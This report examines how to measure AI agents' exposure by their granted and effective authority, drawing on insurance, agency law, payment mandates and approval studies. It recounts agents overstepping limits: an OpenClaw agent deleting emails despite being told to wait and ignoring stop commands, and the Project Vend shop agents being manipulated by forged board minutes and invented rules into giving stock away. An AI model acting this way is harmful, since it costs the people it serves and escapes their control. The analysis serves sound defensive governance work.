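# Measuring the exposure of AI agents by their scope of authority

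## What scope of authority means and why it is used to measure exposure

The scope of authority of an artificial intelligence (AI) agent is the set of actions that an organisation has permitted the agent to take on its behalf, including any limits and conditions. A shop might let an agent answer questions about deliveries but not change a price, or let it pay refunds but only below a certain sum. An organisation can use this scope to describe how much it has put at risk by deploying the agent. The main questions are what the agent may commit the organisation to, what it may decide alone, and what it may publish before anyone has read it.

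### Capability, authority and autonomy

The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading AI companies stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents by their independence in carrying out a user's tasks, while Anthropic defines them by the way a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A simpler definition is enough for questions of authority. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. Tools matter here because they let a language model do more than return text to whoever asked for it. The output of a model connected to a payment system, for example, can move money.

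An agent's authority is its legitimate right to act, as distinct from its capability, which is what it is able to do. Bucci and Lu draw this distinction in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a working draft of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops specifications for digital identity. They note that a system may perform a task accurately and still exceed the scope it was granted. It may also do damage while staying within its scope, if that scope was badly drawn. In their view, an automated system has no authority of its own and exercises only authority that a person or organisation already holds and has passed on, normally in a narrower form. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, give a simple example of such narrowing in an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets.

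Employees usually understand that being able to do something doesn't mean they are allowed to do it, but software needs explicit controls. Where those are missing, Bucci and Lu write, systems "act to the limits of what they can do". An agent's granted authority (what the organisation permits it to do) can therefore differ from its effective authority (what its access and the actual quality of review let it do). If a written rule caps refunds at $200 but the payment system accepts any figure the agent sends, the granted limit is $200 and the effective limit is whatever the payment system will pay. Similarly, if a manager must approve every payment but approves whatever appears on the screen, the agent has more effective authority than the rules allow.

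*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and argues that developers can choose that extent separately from the agent's capability. One of its examples is an agent that runs all day unsupervised but has only a calculator as a tool. That agent has a lot of autonomy but can do very little, while another agent may have many tools and still stop to ask its user for guidance. A level of autonomy therefore leaves out what is at stake in an agent's actions, which is what an organisation worried about losses most needs to know.

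### Three kinds of authority

An agent makes a commitment when it creates an obligation for the organisation, such as a payment, a refund, a price or a contract term. Its commitment limit is the largest obligation it may create without approval, per action or in total. A purchasing agent that may spend $500 on each order of office supplies has a commitment limit of $500 per action. Unless it also has a total limit, it can place a hundred such orders without approval.

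An autonomous decision is one that takes effect without a person approving it first. For example, a bank's agent might freeze a card on suspicion of theft. The bank makes no payment or promise by doing this, but a customer may be left unable to use the card at a hotel.

Unreviewed publication means that an agent releases text or other material to people outside its supervising team before a person has checked it. An agent does this when it posts product descriptions directly to a shop's website, or even when it emails a single customer. Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

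The three kinds of authority overlap. A refund that an agent pays without approval is both a commitment and an autonomous decision, and a published message may contain a promise that a customer relies on. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to a Lloyd's Market Association forum, reflects the second overlap in a specimen exclusion that removes cover both for content disseminated using AI and for promises allegedly made by a chatbot. The simplest way to count actions is to put each one under the kind of authority through which its main loss would arise. A refund then counts as a commitment, and an account closure as an autonomous decision.

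These three measures are one way to organize the subject, not an established standard. We know of no published standard that uses exactly these three, but confirming that none exists would require searching the catalogues of large standards bodies such as ISO and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Existing proposals divide the subject differently. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes, ordered mainly by how easy they are to reverse, while Feng and colleagues use five roles that a user may take, from operator to observer.

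### One model, two jobs

A retailer could give the same language model two different jobs. In the first, the model drafts replies to customers who want refunds, and an employee reads each draft, corrects it, sends it and pays the refund herself. In the second, the model decides whether to grant the refund and instructs the payment system to send it. The model is equally capable in both jobs and equally likely to misjudge a claim. A misjudgement in the first job produces a bad draft, which takes the employee a minute to fix if she catches it, but in the second job the money has already been sent.

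Bucci and Lu likewise hold that a system exercises authority when it commits resources or changes the state of its environment, but not when it only influences decisions by giving advice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* accordingly grades drafting for a person as fully reversible.

The drafting aid still has some exposure. The same paper treats a fully autonomous agent that only reads data as a lower risk, judged on its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The assistant's work is one click away from a payment, so safety depends on the person who clicks. If the retailer's employee stops reading the drafts, her drafting aid becomes close to a refund agent, even though nobody has changed its permissions.

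### How companies already limit employees

Companies have long handled a version of this problem with delegated approval limits. The owners or the board delegate spending power to senior managers, who delegate smaller amounts to the staff below them. In a typical arrangement (the figures are invented), a shop assistant may approve refunds of up to $100, a store manager may approve up to $1,000, and the regional office decides on anything larger. Companies usually record these limits in an authorisation matrix, a table stating which role may take which action, up to what limit, and who approves anything beyond it. An AI agent can have a row in this table like any other role.

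The limits do not depend on skill. The assistant may judge a $400 refund as well as her manager does and still need approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from this feature of human organisations. Its framework, written at the oil company ExxonMobil, gives an agent one rating for what it can do and another for what the company allows it to do. The first rating sets only an upper bound on the second, so a highly capable agent may have little freedom while a less capable one has more within a tight scope. The allowed level should never exceed the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept.

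The comparison with employees has weak points. Bucci and Lu observe that governance frameworks assumed a human delegate, who can interpret an ambiguous instruction, ask about it or decline to act, whereas automated systems work within the rules they receive. A shop assistant can also handle only so many refunds in a shift, so a limit on each refund restrains the total in practice. Software has no such natural limit on volume, so a limit on the total matters more for an agent than for the assistant.

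### An example agent

In this invented example, a retailer uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent may refund up to $200 per order, with no limit on the total. It needs no one's approval to close customer accounts that it suspects of fraud. It also replies to public reviews, and staff do not read its replies before it posts them.

| Kind of authority | What the agent may do | Monthly activity | Yearly activity |
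|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Refund up to $200 per order | 2,000 refunds averaging $60, or $120,000 | 24,000 refunds, or $1.44 million |
| Autonomous decision | Close accounts for suspected fraud | About 50 closures | About 600 closures |
| Unreviewed publication | Reply to public reviews | About 300 replies | About 3,600 replies |

At the present number of refunds, the agent could pay out $400,000 a month without once exceeding its commitment limit, more than three times what it actually pays. The retailer has set no limit on total refunds, so a surge in claims would raise that figure. The other two rows, closures and replies, have no natural dollar value. A wrongly closed account might lose the retailer a year of a customer's business, and a careless reply might have no consequences or bring a defamation claim. Adding 600 closures to 3,600 replies would not give a meaningful total.

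### From authority to exposure

Insurers use "exposure" to mean the amount of activity or value that could produce a loss. They measure separately how often losses occur (frequency) and how large they are (severity). *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a Casualty Actuarial Society textbook, gives the example of an insurer with 2 million units of exposure and 100,000 claims costing $300 million in total. Frequency is the number of claims divided by the units of exposure, or 5%. Severity is total losses divided by the number of claims, or $3,000. Multiplying the two gives an average loss of $150 per unit of exposure.

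The retailer's agent has an exposure of 24,000 refunds a year. If one refund in a hundred goes to someone with no right to it, at the average cost of $60, the yearly loss is $14,400. If fraudsters learn which stories work, so that one refund in twenty is wrong and each costs the full $200, the yearly loss is $240,000. The exposure is the same in both cases, so scope of authority cannot predict losses by itself. It describes the agent's activity, and a loss estimate also requires the frequency and severity of wrong refunds.

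Insurers measure exposure in a unit called the exposure base. Bouska (1989), in *Exposure Bases Revisited*, stresses that it is only a proxy. A car in a locked garage has almost no exposure to a collision and the same car on a crowded street has a good deal, but the insurer charges by the car-month, which averages over such differences. Her examples from American practice include payroll for workers' compensation, and gross sales or payroll for most classes of general liability. Neither unit tracks changes in an agent's authority. If the retailer turned its drafting aid into a refund agent, its sales would stay the same and its payroll might even fall. This is the best reason for measuring authority directly. The number of agent actions is one candidate for a new unit, and *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes pricing each action that has side effects.

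A rating factor is a characteristic of the insured that raises or lowers the price per unit of exposure. Bouska uses proportionality to distinguish rating factors from exposure bases. Two physician-months of malpractice cover cost twice as much as one, so the physician-month works as an exposure base. A driver's age also affects the price, but a sixty-year-old does not usually pay double what a thirty-year-old pays, so age is a rating factor. The retailer's number of refunds looks like an exposure base by this test, since twice as many refunds should bring roughly twice the loss. Whether a person checks the larger refunds looks like a rating factor.

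According to the textbook criteria that Bouska cites, a good exposure base measures exposure accurately, is easy for the insurer to determine and is hard for the insured to manipulate. Granted authority is easy to determine but also easy to manipulate, because a company can write a low limit into its policy while leaving the agent's access unrestricted. Effective authority measures exposure more accurately, but to determine it, someone has to test the payment system and watch the reviewers at work.

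Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. In Werner and Modlin's example, a motor insurer may refuse anyone with two or more convictions for drunk driving. For AI agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that insurers ask whether a system recommends actions or executes them, and how much human oversight it has. The answers to both questions would differ between the retailer's drafting aid and its refund agent.

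It is often unclear whether an existing insurance policy would pay for an agent's mistake. Silent cover is insurance that may pay for AI losses because the policy neither expressly includes nor excludes them. Affirmative cover states which AI losses it pays for. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks, and in 2019 Lloyd's of London decided that every policy must either exclude cyber losses or expressly cover them, starting with property damage (Regulation Tomorrow, *Silent AI risks finally make some noise*, 2026). Cover for AI losses is still ambiguous. At a conference in June 2026, the underwriting director of the International Underwriting Association warned that common clauses in cyber policies could give unintended cover for AI risks (Insurance Times, 2026). A retailer that relies on such a clause may learn only after a claim whether its policy covers an account that its agent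 wrongly closed.

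## Commitments: the Air Canada ruling, Anthropic's shop and signed payment mandates

An agent can commit an organisation by moving money or by making a promise that a customer relies on. Payments are easier to limit, because a payment system can reject any sum above the limit. A customer who reads a promise in a chat window usually does not know what the company allows its agent to offer.

### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

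In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim about a chatbot that offered a customer more than company policy allowed. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

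Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking, and months of emails followed. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still did not refund the difference.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. When Air Canada pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another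 page, Rivers answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Finally, the airline relied on the terms of its tariff, but it never gave the tribunal the text, so Rivers found this defence unproven.

He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which interest and fees raised to C$812.02. (The decision seems to contain two addition errors of $10 each, since its component figures give damages of C$670.88.) The sum is small, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks the same question. A thousand such claims would have cost about C$650,000 in damages.

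Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care and negligently gave false or misleading information, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal did not decide whether the chatbot could change the terms of a ticket, so the case does not settle when an AI agent forms a contract. As a small-claims decision, it also does not bind other courts.

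The type of legal claim can change what a company owes. Suppose a shop's agent tells a customer she can return a $150 coat within a year, when the shop's policy allows 30 days. She buys the coat and brings it back after six months. If the agent's message became a term of the contract, the shop owes her $150. If it was only a misrepresentation, she has to show that she lost money by relying on it, and she may have lost nothing if she would have bought the coat anyway.

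### Whether an internal limit binds the customer

The law on human employees separates two kinds of authority. An employee has actual authority to do what her employer has permitted, which corresponds to an AI agent's granted authority. She has apparent authority when something her employer said or did leads a customer to reasonably believe that she may act for the employer. For example, a store manager whose internal limit is $1,000 might promise a $1,500 refund to a customer who doesn't know about the limit. The company gave her the title and put her in charge of the store, so it would normally have to honour the promise even though she broke its rules.

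Apparent authority does not fit software exactly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. A court may therefore treat the program's message as the company's own without deciding whether the program had authority. Rivers did much the same when he considered the chatbot part of the airline's website.

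US law also allows contracts that no person has read. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing, and so can a program and a customer. If a customer makes a mistake, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, and the program gives her no chance to correct it, the Act lets her undo the order under certain conditions. The Act has no such rule for a company whose program offers too much, so the company has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

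In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law for international contracts that involve automation, including AI (UN Information Service, 2024). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 of the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* covers attribution, or whose action a system's action counts as. The parties to a contract may agree on a procedure for deciding this. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to deny attribution, so a company could not do so simply by showing that its agent's offer surprised it. The article leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law, so it does not by itself make every such offer binding.

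Businesses that deal with each other regularly can use the first part of that rule to settle the question in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for them, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved these. A shopper using a chat window normally hasn't agreed to any such terms.

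Under these rules, an internal limit probably does not bind a customer who has no reason to know of it. The retailer's service agent from the first section may refund up to $200 per order. Suppose it offers a customer, in writing, a full refund on a faulty $350 order. The offer looks normal, and the retailer put the agent there to answer such questions, so the retailer would probably have to pay. A cap in the payment system would stop the agent from sending the $350 but would not cancel the promise. The retailer's insurance may not cover the refund either, since some policies exclude promises made by a chatbot.

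The answer changes if the customer has reason to doubt the offer. Someone who talks the agent into a $5,000 refund on a $50 order can hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the retailer agreed to it. The retailer can also create that doubt by stating in the chat that refunds above $200 need staff approval. A notice elsewhere on the website might not be enough, since Air Canada lost even though a page on its site stated the policy correctly.

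### Anthropic's shop

A company also needs to know whether its agent will keep to a limit when customers argue with it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a test of this with real goods and real money. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, let a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

In the first phase, Anthropic let Claudius choose what to stock and when to restock, set prices, change them directly at the checkout, and reply to customers on the messaging service Slack. Customers soon found that it would agree to almost anything if they kept asking. It gave out discount codes, let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although almost all its customers worked there. When an employee pointed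 this out, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes that it would then sell for less than it had paid. Employees had started ordering the cubes after one of them asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

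For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item in stock. It also added an AI manager named Seymour Cash. Under the rules, Cash had to approve all financial decisions, and every price had to include a margin of at least 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than a hundred, which implies over 800 approvals.

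Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A discount costs the shop part of a sale, but a refund or store credit costs it all of the revenue. Tighter control on discounts had led the agents to be generous with refunds and credits instead. The same could happen if the retailer capped refunds but let its agent issue vouchers freely. Anthropic concluded that the manager had not helped much and might even have been a hindrance. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots.

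Among the changes that helped most was a requirement that Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic. Claudius could also now collect payment before ordering an item. Anthropic gave it no access to any payment interface, so that a person would check every purchase. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on. It is unclear how much each change contributed, because the newer models arrived along with the new procedures and Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

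Some of the worst commitments were small in dollar terms. An employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now, and both AI agents were ready to go ahead. The deal covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher and collect it if the price was lower, so at a January price of $2 a pound it would have owed $540. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to employ anyone. A dollar limit would not have caught either mistake, so the shop needed a list of the kinds of contract its agents could make.

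In November 2025 Anthropic also let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop for three weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, a summary of the newspaper's report, gives the agent's limits as a starting balance of $1,000 and a maximum of $80 per purchase. These limits helped little, according to the full report, which To Vima republished. One journalist invented a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking that rule and said it must stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away.

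By then the shop had lost more than $1,000, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation. A PlayStation costs several times $80, so someone should have had to approve the purchase. The $80 limit applied to Claudius's purchases, not its prices, so Claudius could give away a whole cabinet of stock without exceeding it.

The second version, with a newer model and Seymour Cash in charge, kept prices up for a while. A reporter then produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's power to approve anything. Cash accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic said the agent had fewer guardrails than the models it offers to customers, and the shop ran on models from 2025, so the episode is weak evidence about how easily people could fool a current product. It does show a problem with the design, because prices depended entirely on an AI manager's approval, which the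 reporter removed with a forged document.

### How a signed mandate limits an agent

Another approach is to put the limit in a signed document and have ordinary software check it before any money moves. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, does this for agents that shop on a person's behalf. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. In August 2026, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2. Early accounts mention "intent", "cart" and "payment" mandates, but version 0.2 works differently, according to FARIGATE, a product that verifies agents' payments.

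AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each begins in an open form, which contains the user's conditions, and ends in a closed form, which authorises one particular purchase. The documentation's sample data describes a pair of gold trainers, and a purchase without the user present goes as follows:

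1. The user asks a shopping agent to buy the trainers for no more than $200. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, with the product, the quantity and the permitted merchant, and an open payment mandate with the price limit.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that does not depend on an AI model, shows the user the drafts. She confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates for her. They expire after an hour, and only this agent can use them.
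3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a statement of the item and its price, $199.
4. The agent prepares closed mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own cryptographic key. Each contains a hash of the merchant's statement, which is a short code calculated from the text. If anyone alters the item or the price, the code no longer matches.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details compares the open and closed payment mandates. The price is under $200 and the merchant is on the list, so the company issues a payment token.
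6. The merchant compares the closed checkout mandate with the cart and with the user's conditions, then starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
7. The merchant and the processor issue signed receipts. Together with the mandates, these can serve as evidence if someone later disputes the purchase.

If the user is present, she approves the finished cart herself, so the agent does not need to sign for her. A merchant that is unsure about an order can also require the user to come back and confirm it.

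The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code, not a language model, to carry out every check. A forged board minute might convince the shopping agent that it may spend $500, but the code would still compare the price with the $200 limit. The granted limit is therefore also the effective limit, as long as the companies involved run the checks. The specification also removes much of the uncertainty about hidden limits, because the merchant receives the conditions that concern it and could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent was free to buy something else.

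A mandate cannot show whether a purchase within its limits was sensible, and the specification leaves dispute handling to others. Card companies are still working out how to pass along what a consumer has authorised an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, the body behind the technical standards for chip cards, was developing a framework to give the companies involved in a card payment access to this information, which they do not routinely share today.

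AP2's *Payment Mandate* can include an amount range for each payment, a recurrence rule that restricts how often the agent may pay, and a budget that restricts the total. With the sample values of up to $100.50 per payment and 12 monthly payments, the agent could spend $1,206 in a year. With the sample budget of $1,000, the system would refuse a tenth payment at the maximum because it would raise the total from $904.50 to $1,005.

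A budget is harder to enforce than a limit on each payment, because someone has to keep a running total across purchases. The documentation is also inconsistent, because it defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. A developer who followed the definition and one who followed the example would set limits that differ by a factor of 100.

### Per-action and total limits for the example agent

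The retailer's service agent pays refunds but doesn't buy anything, so AP2 does not cover it. The retailer could still use the same pair of limits. It currently has only the first, so at 2,000 refunds a month the agent could pay out $400,000 without breaking any rule, compared with the $120,000 it normally pays.

The number of refunds can also change. If word spreads that the agent accepts a certain story about a missing parcel, claims might double or go up fivefold, and the per-order limit wouldn't prevent that. If there is also a monthly limit, the agent can pay no more than that limit or $200 times the number of refunds, whichever is smaller. The table uses an invented monthly limit of $150,000, 25% more than the agent normally pays.

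| Refunds claimed in a month | Payout at the $60 average, no total limit | Payout at the $200 limit, no total limit | Most the agent can pay with a $150,000 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $120,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| 4,000 | $240,000 | $800,000 | $150,000 |
| 10,000 | $600,000 | $2,000,000 | $150,000 |

The $150,000 limit covers all the refunds the agent pays in a month. The retailer owes most of these anyway, because the goods were faulty or never arrived, so they aren't losses caused by the agent. The limit only ensures that wrong refunds cannot cost more than $150,000 a month.

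Software could still use up the monthly total in an afternoon by paying 750 refunds of $200. A daily limit would give staff time to notice. The agent normally pays about $4,000 a day, so a daily limit of $10,000 would allow for busy days and stop a fraud after 50 refunds of $200. The monthly limit would still be needed, because 30 days at $10,000 come to $300,000.

Tight limits can also delay legitimate refunds. If legitimate claims double to $240,000 after Christmas, the agent will reach its total with $90,000 still unpaid, leaving 1,500 customers waiting for $60 each. The agent should therefore pass claims to staff once it reaches the total, not reject them, and the retailer might raise the total every January. The retailer might also add a limit per customer, because someone who splits a $600 purchase into three orders of $200 can get all of it back without approval.

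The retailer also has to decide when a refund counts towards the total. AP2 adds a payment to the running total once the system approves it, which could be too late for a customer-service agent. If only payments count, the agent can keep promising refunds after the month's money has run out. A hundred promises of $200 would add $20,000 that the retailer might have to honour. The software should check the remaining budget and set the money aside before the agent makes an offer. Some proposals for reserve budgets would do much the same for agents' actions in general.

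## Decisions taken alone: a deleted inbox and measurements of human approval

A spending limit does not stop an agent from deleting files or closing customers' accounts. The usual safeguard is to require a person's approval first, which helps only if software enforces the requirement and the person checks the action before approving it.

### OpenClaw and the inbox

In February 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails from Summer Yue's inbox, even though she had told it to ask first. Yue directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, where it can read email, manage a calendar and execute commands. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, Li uses the case to explain why agents are hard to insure, and calls the deletion "autonomous,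 immediate, and irreversible".

Yue had asked the agent to go through the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to a post that Willison (2026) copied to his weblog. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger and overflowed the model's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. When this happens, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue believes the summary left out her instruction to wait, so the agent continued the job without her approval.

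Her screenshot shows commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on the agent's keep list. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. It kept going, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes there. She had only tried longer versions of "stop". PC Gamer reported that another user told her afterwards that the single word would have halted the agent.

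Yue had granted the agent authority to make suggestions. Its effective authority included deleting any email in the account, because its access allowed that and her condition existed only as a sentence in a chat. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the case as a sign that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. If Yue had given the agent access to read emails but not delete them, it could have lost her instruction without doing any damage.

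Li's word "irreversible" may be too strong. The agent later wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" the emails, as quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The commands in the screenshot were for Gmail, which keeps trashed messages for 30 days before deleting them permanently, according to Stony Brook University's *Moving a Gmail Message Out of Trash or Spam*. Archived messages stay in the account. So Yue could probably have restored most of what she lost, though Li does not mention whether she did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. All these accounts rest on Yue's own posts.

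Li also points out that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Compaction is a plausible cause, but a leftover instruction is another possibility. Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings files, but she conceded that she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. If compaction lost the condition, software outside the conversation should enforce it. If an old instruction overrode the condition, someone has to clean up the settings. A log of the text that the model received just before its first deletion would help to show which happened, and a list of the affected emails would make them easier to restore.

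The agent's own account is a poor substitute for a log. When Yue asked whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had broken it. But her question contained the rule, so the reply doesn't show that the agent still had it when it began deleting. Repeating the task might not show the cause either, because the same agent can behave differently each time. An insurer that can neither establish what caused the last loss nor reproduce it would struggle to estimate how often such losses occur.

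Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the case also came up at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, called for an audit of the whole chain of an agent's actions. She uses "accountability laundering" to describe companies' habit of blaming the algorithm and claiming to know nothing more.

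### What Anthropic's usage data show

A single deleted inbox cannot show how often agents act without approval. Anthropic tried to measure this across its customers in its study of agent autonomy, using two sets of data. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, such as running a search or sending a message. The calls came from the agents of thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine each call only in isolation. The second set came from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, whose sessions Anthropic could follow from beginning to end.

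The researchers timed each Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Time is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn.

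Anthropic had Claude score the autonomy and risk of the tool calls from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. Some of the trades may have been simulations, which Anthropic could not tell apart from real ones.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

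Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Watching an agent and trying to interrupt it, as Yue did within minutes, is a safeguard only if the interruption works.

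These figures have several weaknesses as measures of authority. They cover one provider, and software engineering makes up nearly half of the tool calls. Claude produced the labels, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In the checks that Anthropic could make, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, for instance when the text included a message from someone who was not directing the agent. The company therefore treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound. A retailer's refund agent could cause the same error, since its conversations contain many messages from shoppers, who do not supervise it. The estimate can also miss human involvement, because staff at an Anthropic customer may review work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

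The 0.8% is easy to misread because it is a share of tool calls. Suppose a refund agent makes 19 calls to look up an order and check the customer's history, then one to pay the refund. Only 5% of its calls move money, but every job ends in a payment. To measure its exposure, an organisation should count completed decisions rather than tool calls.

### How well people review

A count of approvals does not show how many involved any checking. People who see many prompts "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", as Anthropic wrote in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This problem is commonly called approval fatigue. In responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity both described it as a central weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

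*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt told them too little. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

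Three experiments from 2026 tested people who did see an approval prompt. The largest appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts for many users. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

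Yan studied everyday tasks and excluded people who work in the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, and 11 of them were necessary. The other seven went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that can look harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user allows only summary totals to go to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a short prompt gives the reviewer no reason to object. The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four designs of approval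 screen and gave each 12 requests, half of them harmful. The table omits the fourth design, a prompt with more technical detail.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Harmful or excessive actions approved | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding commands | 1,053 | 86.4% | – |
| Yan, everyday tasks | 34 | 40.3% | About 8 seconds (mean) |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds (median) |
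| Hossain and colleagues, full log in time order | 20 | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds (median) |
| Hossain and colleagues, log linked to consequences | 20 | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds (median) |

The rates are not comparable because the tasks differed so much. Some of the approvals in Yan's study were also reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not require but few travellers would mind. Without that action, the rate falls to 32%. Twelve of the 34 let the agent permanently delete the timesheet, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

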